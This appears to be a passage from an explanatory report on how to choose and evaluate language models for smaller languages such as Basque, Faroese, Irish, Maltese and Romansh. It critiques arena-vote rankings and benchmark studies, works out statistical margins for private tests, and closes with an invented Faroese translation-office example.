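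The share of votes that cancel each other out is "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract and 72.28% in the introduction. Neither figure shows that groups of users disagree, because many votes cancel even when one model is clearly ahead. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, the 40 votes for B cancel 40 votes for A, so 80% of the votes cancel. A share of 72% corresponds to an average split of 64 to 36. If everyone had voted by tossing a coin, at least 90% of the votes would have cancelled, given the average of 67 decisive votes per pair of models. Votes can also split because one model writes better poems and the other writes better code, whatever the language.

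### Few votes and large gaps

The main evidence for disagreement is that the language rankings fit the votes better, but a ranking computed from only a few votes will fit them well even if the voters chose at random. With 50 votes and 52 models, each model appears about twice, so hardly any votes contradict one another and some order of the models will agree with nearly all of them. Moondra and colleagues measured each ranking's fit on the same votes they had used to compute it, so this problem would not show up in their figures.

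Small groups also widen the spread of ratings. If a model loses every vote in a group, the fit keeps improving as its rating falls, and the program stops at an arbitrary low number. According to the abstract, grouping by language made the spread about a hundred times larger. A hundred times the global spread would be 27,700 points, or odds of about 10^69 to 1 that the best model beats the worst, which no collection of votes could establish.

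Grok 4's last place may have the same cause. The version in the data dates from 9 July 2025 and the votes end on 25 July, so it could have received votes in Afro-Asiatic languages for at most 17 days. A few early losses could have put it last.

One person may also have cast several of the votes. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's data are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes. In a language with 50 votes, one user could have cast most of them. The data contain no voter identities, so researchers cannot check this directly.

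Moondra and colleagues also fitted rankings to random groups of votes and to groups from particular hours, to check whether grouping alone could explain the spread in the language rankings. Both had much smaller spreads than the language groups. This would be good evidence that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper does not give their sizes. The results for tasks suggest that size also matters. With only ten types of task, those groups are large, and their rankings have small spreads like the global one.

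A fair comparison would match each language's votes with random groups of the same number of votes. If Thai had 300 votes, researchers would draw 300 votes at random from all languages, fit a ranking to them, and repeat this many times. They would then test the Thai and random rankings on Thai votes they had set aside. Without such a test, the comparison with random groups is inconclusive.

However, the paper also reports that among languages with at least 100 votes, the global ranking's fit hardly changed with the number of votes. This suggests that speakers of common and rare languages don't want different models. If they did, the ranking should fit common languages better, because slightly more than half of the votes are in English.

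### Sets of rankings and models

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a "portfolio", a small set of rankings that together suit most voters. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the model the voter preferred at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. Their simplest program starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until the portfolio covers a target share, such as 95%.

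Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users belong to one of five groups whose members have similar preferences.

This result is much less impressive than it looks because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set got it right, so rankings that contradict one another increase coverage. For every vote, either a ranking or its exact reverse would place the winner above the loser. With five rankings in random order, at least one would do so for 1 − (1/2)^5 = 96.9% of the votes. The rankings would also need wide gaps between models to give the winners a 65% chance, and small groups of votes produce such gaps.

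The rankings in the portfolios fit this explanation. For a 65% threshold, the simplest program chose the rankings for Thai, creative tasks in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. These five groups probably don't represent the main preferences of English speakers, who cast most of the votes.

The same approach can produce a set of models instead of rankings. One set of six contains Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. It covers 39% of the votes by the paper's measure, compared with 21% for the global top six. Three of the global top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so almost any more varied set should do better.

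The two percentages may not be comparable either. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on both lists, but alone it covers 16.2% of the votes on one and 10.6% on the other. Each voter also saw only two models, so the researchers had to estimate from the fitted rankings whether the voter would have liked the others.

A portfolio could still be useful to a service that offers several models and lets people choose. Someone who can pay for only one model would need reliable results in their own language to know which one in the portfolio suits it.

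### Tests on votes set aside

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues analysed the same Arena data more cautiously in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). They kept only 23 models and the four most common languages, with 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. They also added a small constant to every count so that a few votes could not produce extreme results, and set aside a fifth of the votes to test their method.

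Their method looks for the mixture of models with the highest possible win rate in its worst language. It chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone when all the votes were pooled, but a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 when it treated the four languages separately. On the votes set aside, such mixtures raised the lowest win rate in any language and slightly reduced the highest. This is better evidence that preferences differ by language, although part of the gain may come from not relying on one model whose lead was partly luck.

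The individual reversals are much less certain. The language groups disagreed most about Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English voters preferred Claude, while the other three groups preferred Gemini, but the comparison rests on 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If the two models in each of the 253 possible pairs among 23 models were equally good in every language, the three smaller groups would all disagree with English on about 32 pairs by chance.

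The results give some reason to expect different preferences in Hausa or Irish, but they don't measure those preferences, because all four languages have plenty of text.

### The Basque arena

The largest set of votes in a smaller language comes from *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, in which Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared ways of adapting a model to Basque. About 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in their arena over 14 days, after registering their education and level of Basque. Most had a university degree and spoke Basque well or natively.

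Participants voted separately on which answer had the better content and which had the better Basque. Those whose two votes conflicted answered a third question about overall quality. A prize draw that rewarded activity brought in more votes but also attracted people who clicked through without judging fairly. The organisers banned those they caught.

The table gives the ratings of five of the 21 models and their average accuracy on nine Basque benchmarks.

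| Model | Overall rating | Content | Language | Basque benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 | 81.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adapted to Basque | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two best adapted versions | 1050 | 1047 | 1038 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 722 | 766 | 783 | 50.8 |

The average score on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the voters' ranking, whether voters judged content, language or overall quality. The correlation was especially strong for four benchmarks originally written in Basque, which cover language proficiency, trivia, public exams, and local and global knowledge. English benchmarks had a positive but not significant correlation on average, and Spanish ones had none. The Danish study described earlier also found that tests in the local language matched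 votes better than English tests did.

The choice of models explains much of this contrast. Eighteen of the 21 were versions of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, and one was the original Llama. The correlations appear to leave out GPT-4o and Claude, which could not be run on some of the tests. The 17 small adapted versions have average English scores of 69 to 75 and Basque scores of 53 to 64. The original small Llama scored higher in English than any of them, at 77, but voters ranked it last because it had not learned enough Basque.

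The study therefore shows that English scores are a bad way to choose among adaptations of one model. They may still help in choosing among frontier models from different companies, which usually differ in English too.

In the only comparison between two frontier models in this arena, voters preferred GPT-4o, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on all nine benchmarks, including those written in Basque. GPT-4o's 35-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of votes by the standard formula, or 52% by the paper's formula, which again uses *e* instead of 10. A user who followed the benchmarks would therefore have lost little. But the benchmarks did not predict which of the two leading models people would prefer, despite a correlation with votes above 0.80 across many versions of Llama.

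### Why very small languages rarely have arenas

The Basque organisers collected about 1,230 votes per model, which gave most overall ratings a margin of 10 to 20 points either way. With a tenth of the votes, the margins would be about three times as wide. An arena in Faroese would need one in every 41 native speakers to match the Basque arena's number of participants. Its organisers would also have to find new voters whenever developers released new models.

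General arenas collect too little data in some smaller languages. Arena's data covers 116 languages, including Irish, Icelandic and Oromo, but not Faroese. The French government's arena, compar:IA, had more than 250,000 votes after 16 months, but about 89% of its prompts were in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). Danish, with some six million speakers, accounted for 1,240 prompts. At two answers per prompt, spread evenly over the arena's 104 models, that would be about 24 answers per model, and not every prompt leads to a vote. The French team wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each language it adds.

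Having many speakers does not guarantee a language many votes. Oromo has far more speakers than Danish, but votes in Oromo can come only from people who know about the arena site, have internet access and choose to write to a chatbot in Oromo. These voters may have quite different needs from other speakers. In July 2026, Arena introduced automatic ratings for models that are still waiting for votes. These ratings can provide an early estimate, but they are not evidence of what Oromo speakers prefer.

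### What voters notice

Human votes can reveal differences that multiple-choice tests miss, because the model has to write a whole answer to a real user's request. One Basque version of Llama, trained further on Basque text alone, had an overall rating of 942 from these votes. With English examples of requests and answers added to its training, the model wrote answers that people clearly preferred, and its rating rose to 1038. Its average on the full set of Basque benchmarks rose only from 62.7 to 64.2.

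People voted separately on language and content, and the rankings differed. Another adapted Llama came eighth for the quality of its Basque but thirteenth for content. GPT-4o led clearly on content, but its Basque was level with that of Claude and the adapted Llama 70B, within the margins of error. Someone who wanted help with wording could therefore have used any of the three.

Voters are less reliable judges of facts. Termignon and colleagues warn that people may favour answers that are long and confident or contain emojis, and may not read both answers carefully. Developers can also train a model to win votes. In April 2025, Arena's organisers said that Meta had customised an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranks ninth in Moondra and colleagues' global ranking, while the standard version is outside the top 15. In July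 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that also accounts for factual accuracy.

The problem could be worse in languages where models write fluently but often get facts wrong, as in Beibitkhan's Mongolian test, because voters who do not know the answer could easily prefer a wrong one.

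## Choosing a model for one language

None of the published evidence covers everything a user needs. The procedure below starts with the evidence that is easiest to get and has fluent speakers evaluate only a few models, because their time is the scarcest resource.

1. Use overall rankings only to draw up a shortlist.
2. Look for results in the language itself, on a similar task.
3. Treat models as tied if chance could explain the difference between them.
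4. Test the remaining models privately, with fluent speakers as judges.
5. Compare the cost of a usable answer in that language.
6. Repeat the test when new models come out.

### Drawing up the shortlist

The model that ranks first overall is often not the best in a given language, so a user should use the overall ranking only to drop the weaker models, keeping three to five candidates. These should come from more than one developer and include a cheaper model, since one such model, Gemini 3 Flash, led both the Irish and the Armenian leaderboards. The user should also add any model made for the language, because overall rankings usually leave such models out.

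Results in the language can then shorten the list, if they are for the right task. Burkert and colleagues keep an updated leaderboard with separate results for each of 30 languages, so someone who needs a proofreader for Basque can ignore the translation scores. For Maltese, MLRS's *A Maltese Evaluation Language Benchmark* has a column for each task as well as an average, and a newspaper that needs a model for headlines should sort by the headline column.

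A tie means the results don't show which model is better, so both should go on to the private test unless one is much cheaper or easier to use.

### How many items to test

Even good public benchmarks can fail to reflect what people prefer, as the Basque arena showed. A private test uses requests from the user's own work. Burkert and colleagues keep their test items private so that the items don't end up in training data, and a user has the same reason to choose unpublished texts.

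The uncertainty of the result depends on the number of items and on whether the models answer the same ones. Suppose that two models with accuracies near 80% each answer 200 separate items. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.04.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about ±8 points. A result of 83% against 77% could therefore easily be chance.

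If both models answer the same items, those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Only the items on which exactly one model is right matter. If these make up a share *q* of *n* items, and the models are close in accuracy, the margin is about

1.96 × √(*q*/*n*).

With 200 items and a *q* of 15%, it is about ±5 points. The table shows what 800 items would give.

| Items | Separate items for each model | Same items, exactly one model right on 15% |
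|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±7.8 points | ±5.4 points |
| 800 | ±3.9 points | ±2.7 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items and four times as much of the speakers' time. Giving both models the same items takes no extra work, and in this example it narrows the margin as much as doubling the number of items would. This works because the models often fail on the same items. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on 32% of the items, and the margin would be back at ±8 points.

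Users can check whether a gap between two models could be due to chance by counting the items on which one model beats the other. If these make up 15% of a 200-item test, there are 30 of them. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any of the 30. A split of 20 to 10 or more uneven would then happen about 10% of the time, and 21 to 9 or more uneven about 4% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a model therefore has to win at least 21 of the 30 to be judged better.

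A test of 200 items is large enough to detect big differences between two models but not small ones. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 15% of items, an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead requires about 120 items, while a 5-point lead requires about 470.

Someone who has to pick a model can still use an uncertain result. A model that is truly 3 points better than another will score higher on 200 shared items about 86% of the time. A larger test is mainly useful when the leading model has a drawback, such as a high price, and the user needs to know whether its lead outweighs that drawback.

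### Speakers as judges

*Rethinking Low-Resource MT* (Scalvini, Debess and colleagues, 2025), a study of translation from English into Faroese, offers a good design for a private test. The researchers collected about 215 English sentences from university documents, the Nordic Council's website and international news. All were recent enough that no model in the study could have trained on them. Two linguists, both native speakers of Faroese, wrote the marking guidelines together. They viewed four translations of each sentence side by side, marked major and minor errors, and scored each translation from 0 to 100.

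The linguists ranked the four models in the same order, although they agreed only moderately on individual scores (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58). *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 17 people who rated translations into Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. When two raters compared the same pair of translations, they agreed only 58% to 69% of the time, depending on what they were judging, but the rank correlation between their overall rankings of the systems was 0.75 to 0.92. A user can therefore trust the judges' overall rankings more than any single judgment.

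Rankings also depend on who the judges are. *Qomhrá* compares how one native speaker of Irish, one second-language speaker and three language models ranked the Irish of six closed models. Both people put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but the native speaker put Claude 4 Sonnet second and GPT-5 mini last, and the second-language speaker reversed those two. The language models put GPT-5 first.

Each person made only 120 judgements, or eight for each of the 15 possible pairs of models if spread evenly, so the lower places in the ranking are uncertain.

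LLM judges may still be good enough to spot large differences in quality. When the researchers had Gemini write one good and one deliberately bad Irish answer to the same request, the native speaker preferred the answer meant to be good in 90 of 91 pairs. Answers from two leading models will rarely differ that much in quality.

### Cost and new versions

Prices per token are a poor basis for comparing costs, because token counts differ between models and some models reason at length before they answer. A simpler measure is each model's bill for the private test divided by its number of usable answers. A model that charges 2 cents per answer and gets 80% right costs 2.5 cents per usable answer. One that charges 1.5 cents and gets 50% right costs 3 cents, not counting the time spent finding and correcting the bad answers.

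Test results soon go out of date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists five versions of Claude Opus released between February and September 2026, and four of Gemini Flash between May and September. Newer versions aren't always better in small languages, as GPT-5.1's drop on the African leaderboard showed.

Repeating the test takes less work if the user keeps the items and the old answers. The judges should mark the new model's answers together with some of the old ones, without knowing which model wrote each. Otherwise, a change in how strictly they mark could look like a change in quality.

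### When a specialised model is better

A specialised model is built or fine-tuned for a particular language or task. The table compares three such models with general models that were at or near the frontier when tested. All three are far smaller than the leading general models. ChrF and BLEU measure how closely a text matches one written by a person. ChrF compares sequences of letters, and BLEU compares sequences of words. COMET is a program that estimates translation quality. Higher scores are better in every row, but scores are comparable only within a row.

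| Task | Measure | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Maltese | chrF | mT5-Small: 75.9 | GPT-4o: 69.7 |
| Maltese sentences from data | chrF | mT5-Small: 31.6 | GPT-4o: 61.8 |
| Maltese headlines | chrF | mT5-Small: 32.2 | GPT-4o: 32.1 |
| English to Faroese | chrF | NLLB 1.3B: 53.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 55.3 |
| English to Faroese | chrF | NLLB 1.3B: 53.5 | GPT-4o: 51.7 |
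| German to Romansh | BLEU | NLLB 1.3B: 42.6 | Gemini 3 Pro: 32.7 |
| Romansh to German | COMET | NLLB 1.3B: 92.5 | Gemini 3 Pro: 94.0 |

In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters on 11 Maltese tasks, and compared them with much smaller models that they had fine-tuned separately for each task. One of the smaller models was BERTu, a Maltese encoder with 126 million parameters. After training on only 701 labelled news texts, BERTu scored 84.9 for sorting news by topic, while the best of the 55 models scored 74.3. For sorting Bible verses, the scores were 77.5 and 34.2.

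Micallef and Borg conclude that small fine-tuned models often do better, but none of the 55 models they compared was a frontier model. They tested one frontier model, GPT-4o, separately, on four writing tasks with 100 items each and no sorting tasks. Its results were mixed, probably because of differences in the training data. For translation, mT5-Small was trained on a million sentence pairs from the same collection as the test. For turning data into sentences, the only Maltese training examples were noisy machine translations, and GPT-4o won by 30 points.

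Once trained, a small model takes very little computation to run. By Micallef and Borg's estimates, fine-tuning BERTu took about as much computation as 2,600 answers from Aya-101, one of the best models in their test. After that, each answer from BERTu took less than 1% as much computation as one from Aya-101. The estimates do not include the work of labelling the training examples.

In the Faroese study, the specialised model was NLLB, a translation model from Meta that already covered Faroese. Scalvini and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 100,000 human-translated sentences and 70,000 sentence pairs produced with the help of a language model. Its chrF score rose from 45.9 to 53.5, which was higher than GPT-4o's score and slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 52.7, though that last difference is small enough to be chance.

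Scalvini and colleagues write that NLLB also beat GPT-4 in the human evaluation, but the linguists marked no translations from GPT-4. The only closed model they judged was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 87.7 to NLLB's 84.8. The two models had the same score for marked errors. NLLB scored 0 on three sentences. Without them its average would have been about 86, so a user who checks every translation would lose little by choosing NLLB.

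The Romansh comparison is newer and shows a much larger advantage. Romansh has six written varieties, and Vamvas and colleagues wanted a model that could write each of them. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate a large collection of real Romansh text into German, then fine-tuned NLLB on the resulting pairs. The fine-tuned model beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 48.4 to 45.3 in Rumantsch Grischun, the variety that governments use and the most common online, but by 40.5 to 17.3 in Sutsilvan, which about 3% of Romansh speakers use. However, both Gemini 3 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash were better than the fine-tuned model at translating from Romansh into German.

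Specialised models may also have an advantage in other languages that the large developers barely cover. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) presents two models for the languages of Uganda, trained partly on scanned books and transcribed radio programmes that weren't available online. The larger model had the best translation score in 24 of 31 languages, in a comparison that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

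In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the latest frontier models are clearly better than the regional ones. Han and colleagues tested two regional models, SEA-LION and Sailor 2, which had translation error scores of 6.0 and 12.6 in the low-resource languages, compared with 3.5 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. SEA-LION scored higher than Luna in reading (74.4 to 65.8), but mainly because Luna lost points for paraphrasing.

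There is no direct comparison for Irish. Qomhrá is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, built by training Qwen3 8B further on Irish and English text. It correctly answered 68% of a set of Irish multiple-choice questions, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, 46% for the original Qwen3 and 39% for UCCIX, an earlier Irish model. But in English-to-Irish translation, UCCIX had a BLEU score of 33 and Qomhrá had 12, partly because Qomhrá tended to keep writing after finishing the translation.

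These tests included no frontier models. Qomhrá's makers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate its training examples into Irish, so they evidently trusted Gemini's Irish. The better reasons to choose Qomhrá are privacy and control, since an organisation can run it on its own computers.

Adapting a model to a language can also make it worse. In *Kakugo* (2026), small models trained for 54 low-resource languages gained an average of 9.9 points in accuracy on a reading test, but the original model did better in Telugu and Bengali. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), models adapted to African languages were worse than the originals at teaching those languages to English speakers. The researchers suggest that the adaptation used the wrong kind of text for a task that depends heavily on English. A specialised model therefore needs to pass the same private test as the others.

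### When the language has no benchmark

Results from a related language are easy to find but can lead to the wrong choice of model. On the 2024 ScandEval leaderboards, GPT-4o was ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Icelandic but well behind it in Faroese.

A related language may also be more useful for some tasks than for others. Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025), in *Family Matters*, trained small English models on a Scandinavian language and then on Faroese. Training on Icelandic first gave the best results in grammar, but no language was reliably best for comprehension. This suggests that an Icelandic leaderboard is more useful for choosing a model to proofread Faroese than for choosing one to answer questions about Faroese texts. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured what helps in training rather than how existing models rank.

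When a language has closely related varieties, a model may write in the wrong one. When Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate into Sutsilvan, its output was much closer to the reference translation in Rumantsch Grischun than to the one in Sutsilvan. A person who knows only Rumantsch Grischun might approve the text, even though a school that teaches in Sutsilvan couldn't use it.

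Translation tests need little material, but the direction of translation matters. Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro at translating from Romansh into German and clearly worse at translating into Romansh. A user who needs Romansh text would therefore choose the wrong model by testing only how well the two understand Romansh. Translating a text into Romansh and back might not reveal the problem either, because it can hide bad writing.

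Users can sometimes build a test from existing data. Kunz and colleagues took 2,000 Faroese questions with known answers, paired each correct answer with a wrong one from the same text, and checked which of the two a model assigned a higher probability. Closed models often don't provide these probabilities, but a user can ask the model to choose between the answers. Someone still has to read the test items for mistakes. To test grammar, Kunz and colleagues used sentences in which a program had moved the verb to create an error, but some were still correct because Faroese word order is flexible.

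Speakers' judgements are the most direct evidence, but they can mislead too, for instance when the speakers don't know whether an answer is true. Models can also invent words that a learner could easily take for real ones. One model in the Faroese study translated "artificial intelligence" as *telduheimsniðgóðskapur*, a well-formed compound that no Faroese speaker uses.

### A worked example in Faroese

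Suppose a government office in the Faroe Islands translates 10,000 paragraphs a year from English into Faroese, and a translator corrects the drafts before publication. The office, the four models and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The shortlist has model A, which leads the overall ranking; model B, a cheaper model from the same developer; model C, the best model from another developer; and model D, a small translation model fine-tuned for Faroese. EuroEval's Faroese tests cover grammar, names, sentiment and reading but not translation, so the office can't use them to decide. The study by Scalvini and colleagues does cover translation. The general models it tested are out of date, but NLLB's good result is a reason to include D.

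The office takes 200 paragraphs from recent unpublished documents and has all four models translate them. Two Faroese translators judge the translations in random order, without seeing the models' names. They count a translation as usable if it has no major error, and they settle disagreements by discussion.

| Model | Usable translations | Only A's usable | Only this model's usable | A's lead in points |
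|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 172 (86%) | – | – | – |
| B | 166 (83%) | 17 | 11 | 3.0 ± 5.2 |
| D | 160 (80%) | 27 | 15 | 6.0 ± 6.4 |
| C | 150 (75%) | 31 | 9 | 11.0 ± 6.2 |

The office rules out Model C because it is clearly worse than A. The other two models could be as good as A, so the office compares costs. Correcting an unusable paragraph takes six minutes, which costs $4 at $40 an hour.

| Model | Price per paragraph | Expected correction per paragraph | Total for 10,000 paragraphs |
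|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.020 | $0.56 | $5,800 |
| B | $0.004 | $0.68 | $6,840 |
| D | $0.001 | $0.80 | $8,010 |

A costs five times as much as B, but the difference is only $160 a year. If A's 3-point lead is real, it saves $1,200 a year in corrections. A lead of 0.4 points would cover the higher price, so A is the better bet even though the test results don't establish that it is better than B.

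Extending the comparison of A and B to 800 paragraphs would roughly halve the margin of error. But each of the two translators would have to judge 1,200 more translations. At a minute per translation, this would take 40 hours in total and cost $1,600, more than A's lead is likely to be worth in a year. The office therefore chooses A and keeps the 200 paragraphs for testing the next version. If its documents were confidential, it might prefer to run D on its own computers, which would cost about $2,200 more a year.
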